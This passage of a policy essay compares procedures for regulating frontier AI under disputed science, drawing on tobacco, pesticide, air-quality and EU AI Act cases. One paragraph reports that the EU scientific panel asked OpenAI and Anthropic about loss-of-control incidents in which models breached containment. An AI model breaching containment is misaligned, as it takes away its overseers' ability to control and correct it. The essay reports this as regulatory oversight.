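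This study examined a real comment procedure, but it doesn't show that the comments misled the FDA. E-cigarettes had been on the US market for only about seven years, so there was less published research to cite. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2019 that the FDA's draft of the final rule would have taken flavoured products off the market unless the agency authorised them. FDA officials had apparently concluded that the evidence justified a restriction, but White House reviewers removed the provision before the rule came out in 2016.

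Tracing a conflict of interest takes work that busy officials may skip. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* describes how researchers graded the evidence that tobacco companies sent to a British consultation on plain packaging. They looked for a disclosure first in each submission, then in the cited source, and then on the internet. Simply counting citations of industry evidence can also mislead. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, a study of New Zealand's consultation on e-cigarettes, found that health organisations had also cited tobacco industry evidence, in three cases to expose the industry's tactics.

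Internal documents can show how a company judged its own success. *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations* describes an EPA decision on phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco. A stricter workplace limit would have added a safety factor for differences between animals and people. An industry coalition opposed it, and the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds took a leading part on the scientific issues. In 1999 the EPA dropped the safety factor and kept the old limit of 0.3 parts per million, on condition that manufacturers do more research if a consultant's review proved inadequate. One coalition member observed that the extra work would take years, during which the old limit would stay in place. R.J. Reynolds credited its scientific leadership with saving "many millions of dollars".

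The coalition's scientific arguments might still have been right, since a company can profit from a correct argument. But the case shows how a promise of more research can favour whoever benefits from the existing rule. An AI agency that accepted such a promise could set a deadline for the results and say in advance what it would do if they didn't arrive.

### How people read mixed evidence

The best-known experiment behind the hardening thesis was about the death penalty, not regulation. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one indicating that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, while the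 other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half the students, the researchers swapped the results between the two methods, so that neither method always favoured the same side.

Students rated the study that supported their own view as more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading studies on both sides, supporters and opponents each said they held their original views more strongly. If officials and commenters reacted this way, adding good studies on both sides to a docket would increase their disagreement.

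The first result has held up better than the second. Lord and his colleagues had asked students how much their attitudes had changed. In the 1990s, Arthur Miller and colleagues, and separately Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto, also measured attitudes directly before and after people read the evidence. They found little or no polarisation this way, even though some participants reported it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), ran three larger survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign that contrary evidence pushed people further in the opposite direction.

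People can therefore judge evidence unfairly and still learn from it. Someone who gives a study that contradicts their view half the weight it deserves will change their view too slowly, but in the right direction. This is a much milder problem than the original experiment suggested. However, the participants in these experiments had little at stake. An official who has spent two years on a proposal, a scientist whose employer would have to delay a product, or someone who has to defend a position in public might react more strongly.

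Opposing sides may also be reading different evidence. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) compared the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party, and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. Some of this gap is to be expected, because a paper cited in only one document can't be shared between the parties, and the parties work on different subjects. But the figure is also consistent with each side collecting research that suits it. An agency docket should be less prone to this, because officials have to answer significant studies from both sides.

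The death penalty experiments and the citation study suggest ways positions could harden, though neither observed a comment procedure. Hemmerich and colleagues, West and the air toxics researchers did study rulemaking, but none measured participants' beliefs before and after it.

### How to test the hardening thesis

A direct test would need those measurements. Researchers could privately ask officials, developers and critics for numerical forecasts before an agency published a proposal, and again after the final rule. Privacy matters because people write public comments partly for tactical reasons, not only to state their beliefs. Researchers might ask how likely it is that some model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations will complete a specified cyberattack, unaided, within two years.

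The test would also need a comparison group, because news about AI could change everyone's views during the proceeding. Suppose that similar experts read the same docket but did not comment, and that the average forecasts came out like this, with invented figures:

| | Developers: before → after | Critics: before → after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in the proceeding | 10% → 8% | 50% → 60% | 40 points | 52 points |
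| Only read the docket | 10% → 15% | 50% → 52% | 40 points | 37 points |

The gap grew by 12 points among participants and shrank by 3 among readers, so taking part seems to have added 15 points of disagreement. A researcher who surveyed only participants would report an increase of 12 points. One who compared public filings might find a large gap at both dates and conclude that nothing had changed.

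Even this wouldn't show that participation was the cause, because people who choose to comment may already be more stubborn. An agency can't test this with a randomized trial, since it can't lawfully stop half the public from commenting. Researchers could instead recruit scientists with no stake in the rule and randomly assign them to write either a comment for one side or a neutral summary of the same evidence. Comparing the two groups' forecasts afterwards would isolate the effect of arguing a case, though it would leave out the effects of money and careers.

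Researchers could use the same forecasts to test whether the comments inform regulators. After two years, they could score each forecast by its squared error, with lower scores being better. If the cyberattack happened, a forecast of 10% would score 0.81 and a forecast of 60% would score 0.16. If officials' scores improved more than those of comparable experts who had not read the comments, the officials probably learned something from the comments. Accuracy also matters when judging whether positions have hardened, since people who become more confident because they are right have done nothing wrong.

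Few agencies would volunteer, because their lawyers would worry that opponents could use a recorded early forecast to argue that officials had prejudged the rule or ignored their own doubts. An independent body could hold the answers under seal until litigation ended. A single rule would also involve too few frontier developers to produce reliable averages, so researchers would need to question many individuals across several proceedings. *A review of public comments*, a study of comments on Medicare coverage of an Alzheimer's treatment, notes that there are no well-accepted measures of whether public engagement improves the substance of a decision. Forecasts could measure factual accuracy, but not whether officials chose an acceptable level of risk.

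### Should AI regulators wait for more evidence?

People debating AI regulation now cite the tobacco industry's calls for more research as a precedent. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that requiring a very high standard of proof can delay regulation. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s postponed regulation by demanding stronger evidence.

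Casper and his co-authors also argue that evidence is harder to get for some AI risks than for others. Researchers can count wrong answers more easily than they can measure a slow loss of human control, only harms that have already happened leave records, and AI companies control much of the data. A government that waits for equally strong proof of every danger will therefore tend to neglect the ones that are hardest to study. They want early regulation to focus on finding out more, through measures such as registering models, assessing risks and monitoring systems after release.

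In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues view the phrase "evidence-based" more favourably but make similar proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure about safety practices, track harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Several of the group also worked on California's frontier AI report. The state's later law puts part of this programme into practice by requiring incident reports and published safety frameworks.

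Chemical regulation shows the effect of such a duty. Meyer and colleagues explain that US pesticide law requires companies to supply toxicity data before they can register a product, whereas the law on industrial chemicals does not. Data for most of the roughly 40,000 chemicals in US commerce remain inadequate, and the government has banned or restricted fewer than ten since Congress amended the industrial chemicals law in 2016. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because pesticides are meant to be poisonous and should be tested more. But a regulator that can't demand data has to depend on what companies and academics happen to produce.

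Governments can also learn by making decisions while acknowledging what they don't know. When Congress required the EPA to consider the combined risk of similar pesticides, the agency knew little about mixtures of pyrethroids, a common group of insecticides, so it started a research programme. The programme produced data on doses and exposure that academic funders would probably not have paid for.

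Tran and colleagues side with Casper. They describe the AI industry's calls for evidence-based policy as a potential delay tactic, and they think businesses' low citation rates conflict with those calls. The criticism is too broad. The paper's business category includes many companies that never made such calls, and a company can sincerely want better evidence while citing little in a comment. A commenter's motive also doesn't determine whether its scientific claim is correct. If a benchmark can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, officials shouldn't require it, even if the developer pointing this out wants to avoid all regulation.

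The strongest objection to early action is that governments find mistakes hard to undo. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but difficult and expensive to control by the time those effects are clear. Regulation can become entrenched in the same way, as companies build compliance departments around it and officials defend it. The nuclear regulator, for example, required overcautious cooling calculations from 1973 and did not begin accepting alternatives until 1988.

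How long a mistake lasts is therefore central to the choice. Suppose that research will show within a year whether a proposed rule works, and that this research will happen whether or not the government acts. Acting now is better than waiting if:

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *C* × *T*

Here *q* is the chance that the rule is good, *G* is a good rule's first-year gain, *C* is the yearly cost of a bad rule, and *T* is the number of years a bad rule would last. With even odds, a gain of $3 billion and a cost of $1 billion a year, acting now is better only if officials would repeal a bad rule in less than three years. The case for acting is stronger if the research depends on data that only the rule would produce, because officials would then learn much less by waiting.

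This favours reporting duties over lasting restrictions, since a reporting duty usually does less harm if it turns out to be misguided. A warning that may prove false could justify delaying one model for a few weeks but not banning it permanently. The formula is less helpful for a possible catastrophe, where *G* might be enormous, *q* very uncertain and the loss irreversible. Someone who gives such losses great weight will accept a higher risk of a bad rule than someone who does not, and more evidence about *T* will not resolve that disagreement.

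Rules that generate evidence can also entrench a mistake. If developers have to report test results only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, officials will learn much more about those models than about smaller ones. Each year's data could then seem to confirm that the large models are the dangerous ones, because nobody had to report results for the others. To check whether the threshold is in the right place, an agency would also have to collect results from a sample of models below it.

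## Which other procedures handle disputed science better?

When the science is disputed, officials need to find evidence they lack, learn exactly where experts disagree, and keep the decision about how much risk to accept with people accountable to voters or legislators. Notice and comment is fairly good at bringing in new evidence but bad at showing where experts disagree, because each commenter presents only one side. Some other procedures do one of these jobs better, but none does all three, so most are more useful as additions to a comment process than as replacements.

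### Advisory committees and peer review

In peer review, outside specialists check a scientific document for errors before an agency relies on it. White House guidance from 2004 tells agencies to have influential scientific information peer reviewed, and to answer the reviewers in writing when the document is a highly influential assessment. It also tells them to leave policy decisions to officials. Reviewers mostly check evidence the agency already has, so they catch mistakes more often than they supply new data.

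A standing committee can follow a subject for years. The best-known US example is the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which advises the EPA on national limits for common air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires its seven members to include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician, and one representative of state air pollution agencies, according to Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on CASAC Nominations 2025* (2025). The committee reviews the EPA's draft assessments in public, and the EPA must explain any important difference between its proposal and the committee's advice.

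Courts take the advice of the EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) seriously, but they don't always require the agency to follow it. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld an ozone limit looser than the one the committee had recommended, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its recommendation rested on science or on a policy judgment about the margin of safety. Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's commentary, therefore overstates the committee's influence when it calls agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review". When a committee separates its scientific findings from its policy judgments, officials have a harder time ignoring the science but are freer to set policy themselves.

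Because the advice is influential, each administration also has a reason to choose the advisers. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists that had been helping the committee with fine particles, or soot. The Union of Concerned Scientists then hosted an independent meeting of twenty scientists. In October 2019 they concluded that the limits were too lenient (Common Dreams, 2019) and recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. The official committee reviewed the same EPA draft that autumn and was divided. Most members thought the case for a stricter annual limit was insufficient, and the EPA kept the limit at 12.

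The next administration appointed a new committee in 2021. Its draft letter of February 2022 called the standard inadequate, according to EDF's *EPA Science Advisory Committee Draft Letter Recommends EPA Strengthen Particulate Pollution Standard* (2022), and the EPA lowered the annual limit to 9 in 2024. New studies had come out in the meantime, so the change of membership can't explain the whole reversal. The two groups in 2019 reviewed the same draft, so comparing them gives stronger evidence that the choice of members affected the advice.

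The Trump administration dismissed the members again in January 2025, according to NAM's *EPA Appoints New CASAC*. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that their replacements, named in March 2026, include two industry representatives but no academic researchers, who usually make up most of the committee. Some dismissed advisers have formed a parallel group under two nonprofits, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. The public may therefore again receive two sets of scientific advice, but the special rule requiring the EPA to address committee advice covers only the official committee's.

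Environmental Protection Network's *CASAC July 22 Meeting Comments* (2026) recommends bringing back specialist panels for every pollutant review. This would help, since CASAC's seven members can't cover toxicology, epidemiology and atmospheric chemistry in depth, but an administrator who dislikes a panel could disband it, as the EPA did in 2018. A frontier AI committee would be harder to capture if Congress fixed members' terms, staggered them across administrations and let several bodies appoint members. It would also need to work faster. The law calls for air quality reviews every five years, but the EPA's 2012 and 2020 decisions on soot were eight years apart.

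### Negotiated rulemaking

In negotiated rulemaking, an agency and the groups a rule would affect try to agree on a draft before the agency proposes it. They decide which points matter most to them and make trade-offs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes. The lawyer Philip Harter, who set out the method in 1982, wanted the talks to have an impartial mediator, a negotiator from the agency and, unless the participants agreed otherwise, a requirement that everyone consent to any decision. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), the agency's negotiator could also tell the others what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990.

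Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected quicker rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that it saved no appreciable time. Opponents had gone to court over six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. He argued that formal negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who gets to take part and what the agreement meant.

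Harter replied in 2000 that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and had counted minor challenges the same as serious ones. He also claimed that negotiation produced better rules. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter had no credible evidence for this. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin had by then interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. The negotiators reported learning more and rated their rules more highly, but their ratings may have been biased by the months they had spent reaching an agreement.

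Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. Six of them were challenged, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Still, that record casts doubt on the promise that negotiation would largely prevent lawsuits. Even after a committee agrees, the final rule can take years. A committee on construction crane safety reached consensus in 2004, but OSHA didn't issue the final rule until 2010.

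Negotiation suits questions that can sensibly be settled by compromise, such as whether developers should report every quarter or twice a year, but it is a poor way to find out whether a safety test works. If one side wants a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the other wants 10²⁷, they may settle on 10²⁶ without learning anything about which models are dangerous, and readers of their joint draft will not see the dispute. Because the draft must be unanimous, each large developer can also veto it. The agency can still reject the result, but it will be reluctant to do so after months of bargaining.

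### Structured expert elicitation

Structured elicitation shows how much experts disagree by asking them for numbers. Each expert answers privately, reads the others' anonymous reasons and then answers again. The EPA used a version of this method to ask 12 experts how many deaths a reduction in fine particles would prevent. Roman and colleagues reported in 2008 that the answers suggested larger benefits and more uncertainty than the EPA's usual analysis. The usual analysis based its uncertainty estimates mainly on the statistical error in published studies, so it left out doubts about whether those studies had measured the right thing.

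Suppose that three experts estimate the chance that some model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations will complete a specified cyberattack unaided within two years. They answer 10%, 30% and 80%. An agency could combine these invented forecasts in several ways:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle forecast | 30% |
| Simple average | (10 + 30 + 80) ÷ 3 | 40% |
| Average of the odds (geometric mean) | Odds of 0.11, 0.43 and 4 give 0.58 | 37% |
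| Weighted by past accuracy | 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 | 25% |

The weights in the last row are based on how forecasters answered test questions whose answers the agency already knows, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. If a rule took effect whenever the estimate passed 35%, the method of combining the forecasts would determine whether it took effect. Officials should therefore choose that method before they see the forecasts, and publish the individual forecasts alongside the combined one.

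The squared error of a simple average of the experts' forecasts is never larger than the average of their individual squared errors, although the best expert may still beat it. If the attack happens, the three experts' squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, or about 0.45 on average, while the combined forecast of 40% has an error of 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the experts' errors average about 0.25, and the combined forecast's error is 0.16.

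Elicitation doesn't necessarily produce agreement. In a 2023 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The exercise was still useful because it showed that the disagreement did not come from a simple misunderstanding.

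A small panel could answer a few questions in a month or two, though the EPA's soot study took several years. Interest groups could capture the procedure mainly by influencing the choice of experts and the wording of the questions. Officials still make the value judgments, as long as nobody asks the experts what level of risk is "acceptable".

### Citizen panels

Citizen panels can inform that choice. Organisers recruit a roughly representative group, give its members balanced briefings and time with experts on several sides, and measure their opinions before and after. Texas electric utilities held eight such panels between 1996 and 1998, and the share of participating customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52% to 84%.

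South Korea used a panel for a more bitter dispute. In 2017 the government paused work on two partly built nuclear reactors while 471 citizens studied whether to finish them:

| | First survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 57.2% |
| Cancel them | 27.6% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% |

Both sides gained support, mainly because undecided people made up their minds. The government, which had promised to respect the result, resumed construction. The process took about three months, much less time than the British inquiry into Windscale.

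A citizens' panel can change its members' opinions without improving them. The people who write the briefings have a lot of influence, and a control group that received no briefing would help separate the panel's effect from that of the news. Citizens also produce no new scientific evidence, so a frontier AI panel shouldn't vote on whether a benchmark predicts how a model behaves in use. It could reasonably consider how much benefit would justify a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster, and give officials better evidence of informed opinion than a count of form letters. Officials should keep the final decision and explain any departure from the panel's conclusions, since a government that promises in advance to obey the panel gives the decision to people whom voters can't remove.

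### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already have a shared summary of the science on frontier AI in the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined draft. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The writers made no policy recommendations, which leaves the value choices to governments.

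The writers try to explain why experts disagree. Economists differ over AI's effect on jobs, for example, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. For progress up to 2030, the report sets out four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has a mechanism and a historical parallel, such as airliner speeds, which stopped rising after about 1960. A regulator could ask commenters which mechanism they expect and what evidence they have for it.

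But the report gives no count of the experts on each side of the jobs debate, and it calls all four scenarios plausible without giving probabilities. An official deciding how often to review a benchmark needs to know whether the chance of acceleration is 5% or 50%, and elicitation could provide that estimate.

The report also goes out of date quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and gives 20 to 30 minutes as the length of software tasks that the best models completed 80% of the time. METR's May 2026 result was over three hours. A yearly synthesis is a good starting point for officials, but they would need to check its figures against newer evidence before using them in a rule.

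### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has a panel that can seek evidence from developers. Its 60 experts advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and can warn it of systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the experts can't be employees of a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public.

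The panel's lead expert on a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer if a third of the panel's members agree. The office has two weeks to decide and may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the lead expert and up to two colleagues see the documents. This limit protects trade secrets while letting someone outside the company and the agency check the data. The panel can also hold hearings with outside groups, and must publish a list of participants and the conclusions.

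The panel has begun to use its access. Between October 9 and November 23, 2026, it contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say when models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed. Few companies would volunteer this information in a public comment. It is too early to say what the panel will do with the answers, because in late November its members were still defining their first topics.

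The panel is less well designed for stating disagreement. A formal alert about a model needs a majority of all members, or 31 of 60, and the regulation doesn't require the panel to record minority views. If 28 members thought a model was dangerous, there would be no alert, and the public might never learn how close the vote had been. The panel could fix this by requiring dissenting opinions in its rules of procedure.

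The regulation calls for at least one expert from each member state that has a qualified applicant, and for four-fifths of the panel to come from the EU and its close partners. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) worried about these national quotas because he doubted that every small country had a suitable specialist, and he wanted people with direct experience of testing frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists several members with that experience, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing group Apollo Research, so the quotas didn't keep such people out.

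At least ten of the panel's 60 members, including Bengio, helped write, advised on or reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, so officials shouldn't treat agreement between the panel and the report as two independent confirmations. The Commission also took almost a year to recruit the panel, from opening applications in June 2025 to announcing the members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An agency with a 180-day deadline would need a panel already in place.

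### Scheduled revision of thresholds

A fixed review date lets officials act on imperfect evidence without treating the first answer as permanent. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms seem to cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year, though the studies can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. That is a much narrower range than the 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*. With *r* again as the yearly factor, the computation needed would shrink this many times over between reviews:

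| Time between reviews | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 years | 32 | 243 | 7,776 |

California's yearly review would keep this drift fairly small, while a five-year cycle like the one for air quality would be far too slow. The EU has no fixed cycle. The Commission must amend the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold "when necessary" (European Commission, *Article 51*). A review was among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

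A statutory review deadline gives outsiders grounds to sue when officials miss it, but it doesn't ensure a punctual review, as the EPA's record on soot shows. Each review is also a new opportunity for lobbying, which an agency could limit by saying in advance which measurements would lead it to raise or lower the number.

### A redesigned comment process

An agency could combine the most useful parts of these procedures with notice and comment. The times below are rough estimates:

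| Step | Tested or proposed? | Extra time | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early call for evidence | In regular use; effect on accuracy unmeasured | 45–60 days before drafting | High if only companies hear about it |
| Questions that ask for data | In regular use, as in NIST's request on AI agents | Very little | Companies choose which results to send |
| Asking what would change the commenter's mind | Tried with forecasters; a proposal for rulemaking | Very little | People may set impossible standards |
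| Reply round | In regular use at the FCC; effect on accuracy unmeasured | 15–30 days | Favours groups that can read every filing |
| Table of disputed claims | Climate scientists publish replies to each comment; sorting them by claim is a proposal | 2–4 weeks of staff time | Whoever words the claims can tilt them |

The early call would come before officials chose a threshold or benchmark. Industry already has informal access at that stage, so a public call mostly helps everyone else. The agency could pay a few university laboratories to reply and ask its advisory committee to list the main disputes.

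Officials should ask specific questions. If they ask "Is 10²⁶ the right threshold?", commenters will probably just take a side. It would be better to ask for each tested model's estimated computation, the number of attempts and the scoring method, and then what result would persuade the commenter to accept a threshold ten times higher or lower. Some will answer tactically, but if a trade association names a result, critics can test for it, and if it says no result could persuade it, officials will know how much weight to give its technical objections.

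In the reply round, commenters would respond only to data and arguments already in the docket. In the Commerce Department's proceeding, for example, someone could have challenged the trade associations' estimate of reporting hours. A page limit and a ban on new studies, except tests that show an earlier result was wrong, would keep commenters from submitting another huge volume of material.

The table would be the most valuable step, because an agency's preamble usually scatters its answers over many pages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has shown that detailed replies are possible on a large scale. The authors of its 2021 report on physical science dealt with 78,007 review comments, and the panel published the comments with the replies. They had several years, however. An AI agency could save time by answering each claim only once. The invented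 dispute over 40 models might produce these entries:

| Disputed claim | Evidence | Agency's answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: 10²⁶ misses dangerous models | The university found three; the association, using a harder test, found none | It misses three, because the law covers models that only contribute to a catastrophe | A larger study using the university's measure |
| Value: missing three is acceptable for a year | Staff can examine about 12 models; a citizen panel was divided | Yes, with a review after 12 months | More staff, a new instruction from Congress or a serious incident |

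Separating facts from values this way would make it harder for officials to present a policy choice as a scientific finding. For the two or three factual claims that matter most, the agency could add a short expert elicitation and print the spread of forecasts beside its answer. Commenters should see a draft of the list before the reply round, so they can object if officials have worded a claim unfairly or left one out. At each scheduled review, the agency would first check whether anything listed in the last column had happened.

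The core of this would fit into the FRONTIER Act's 180 days. A 60-day comment period could be split into 45 days for comments and 15 for replies, and staff could build the table as they read. The early call would have to come before the 180 days began, but Commerce could issue it as a request for information while Congress was still debating the bill.
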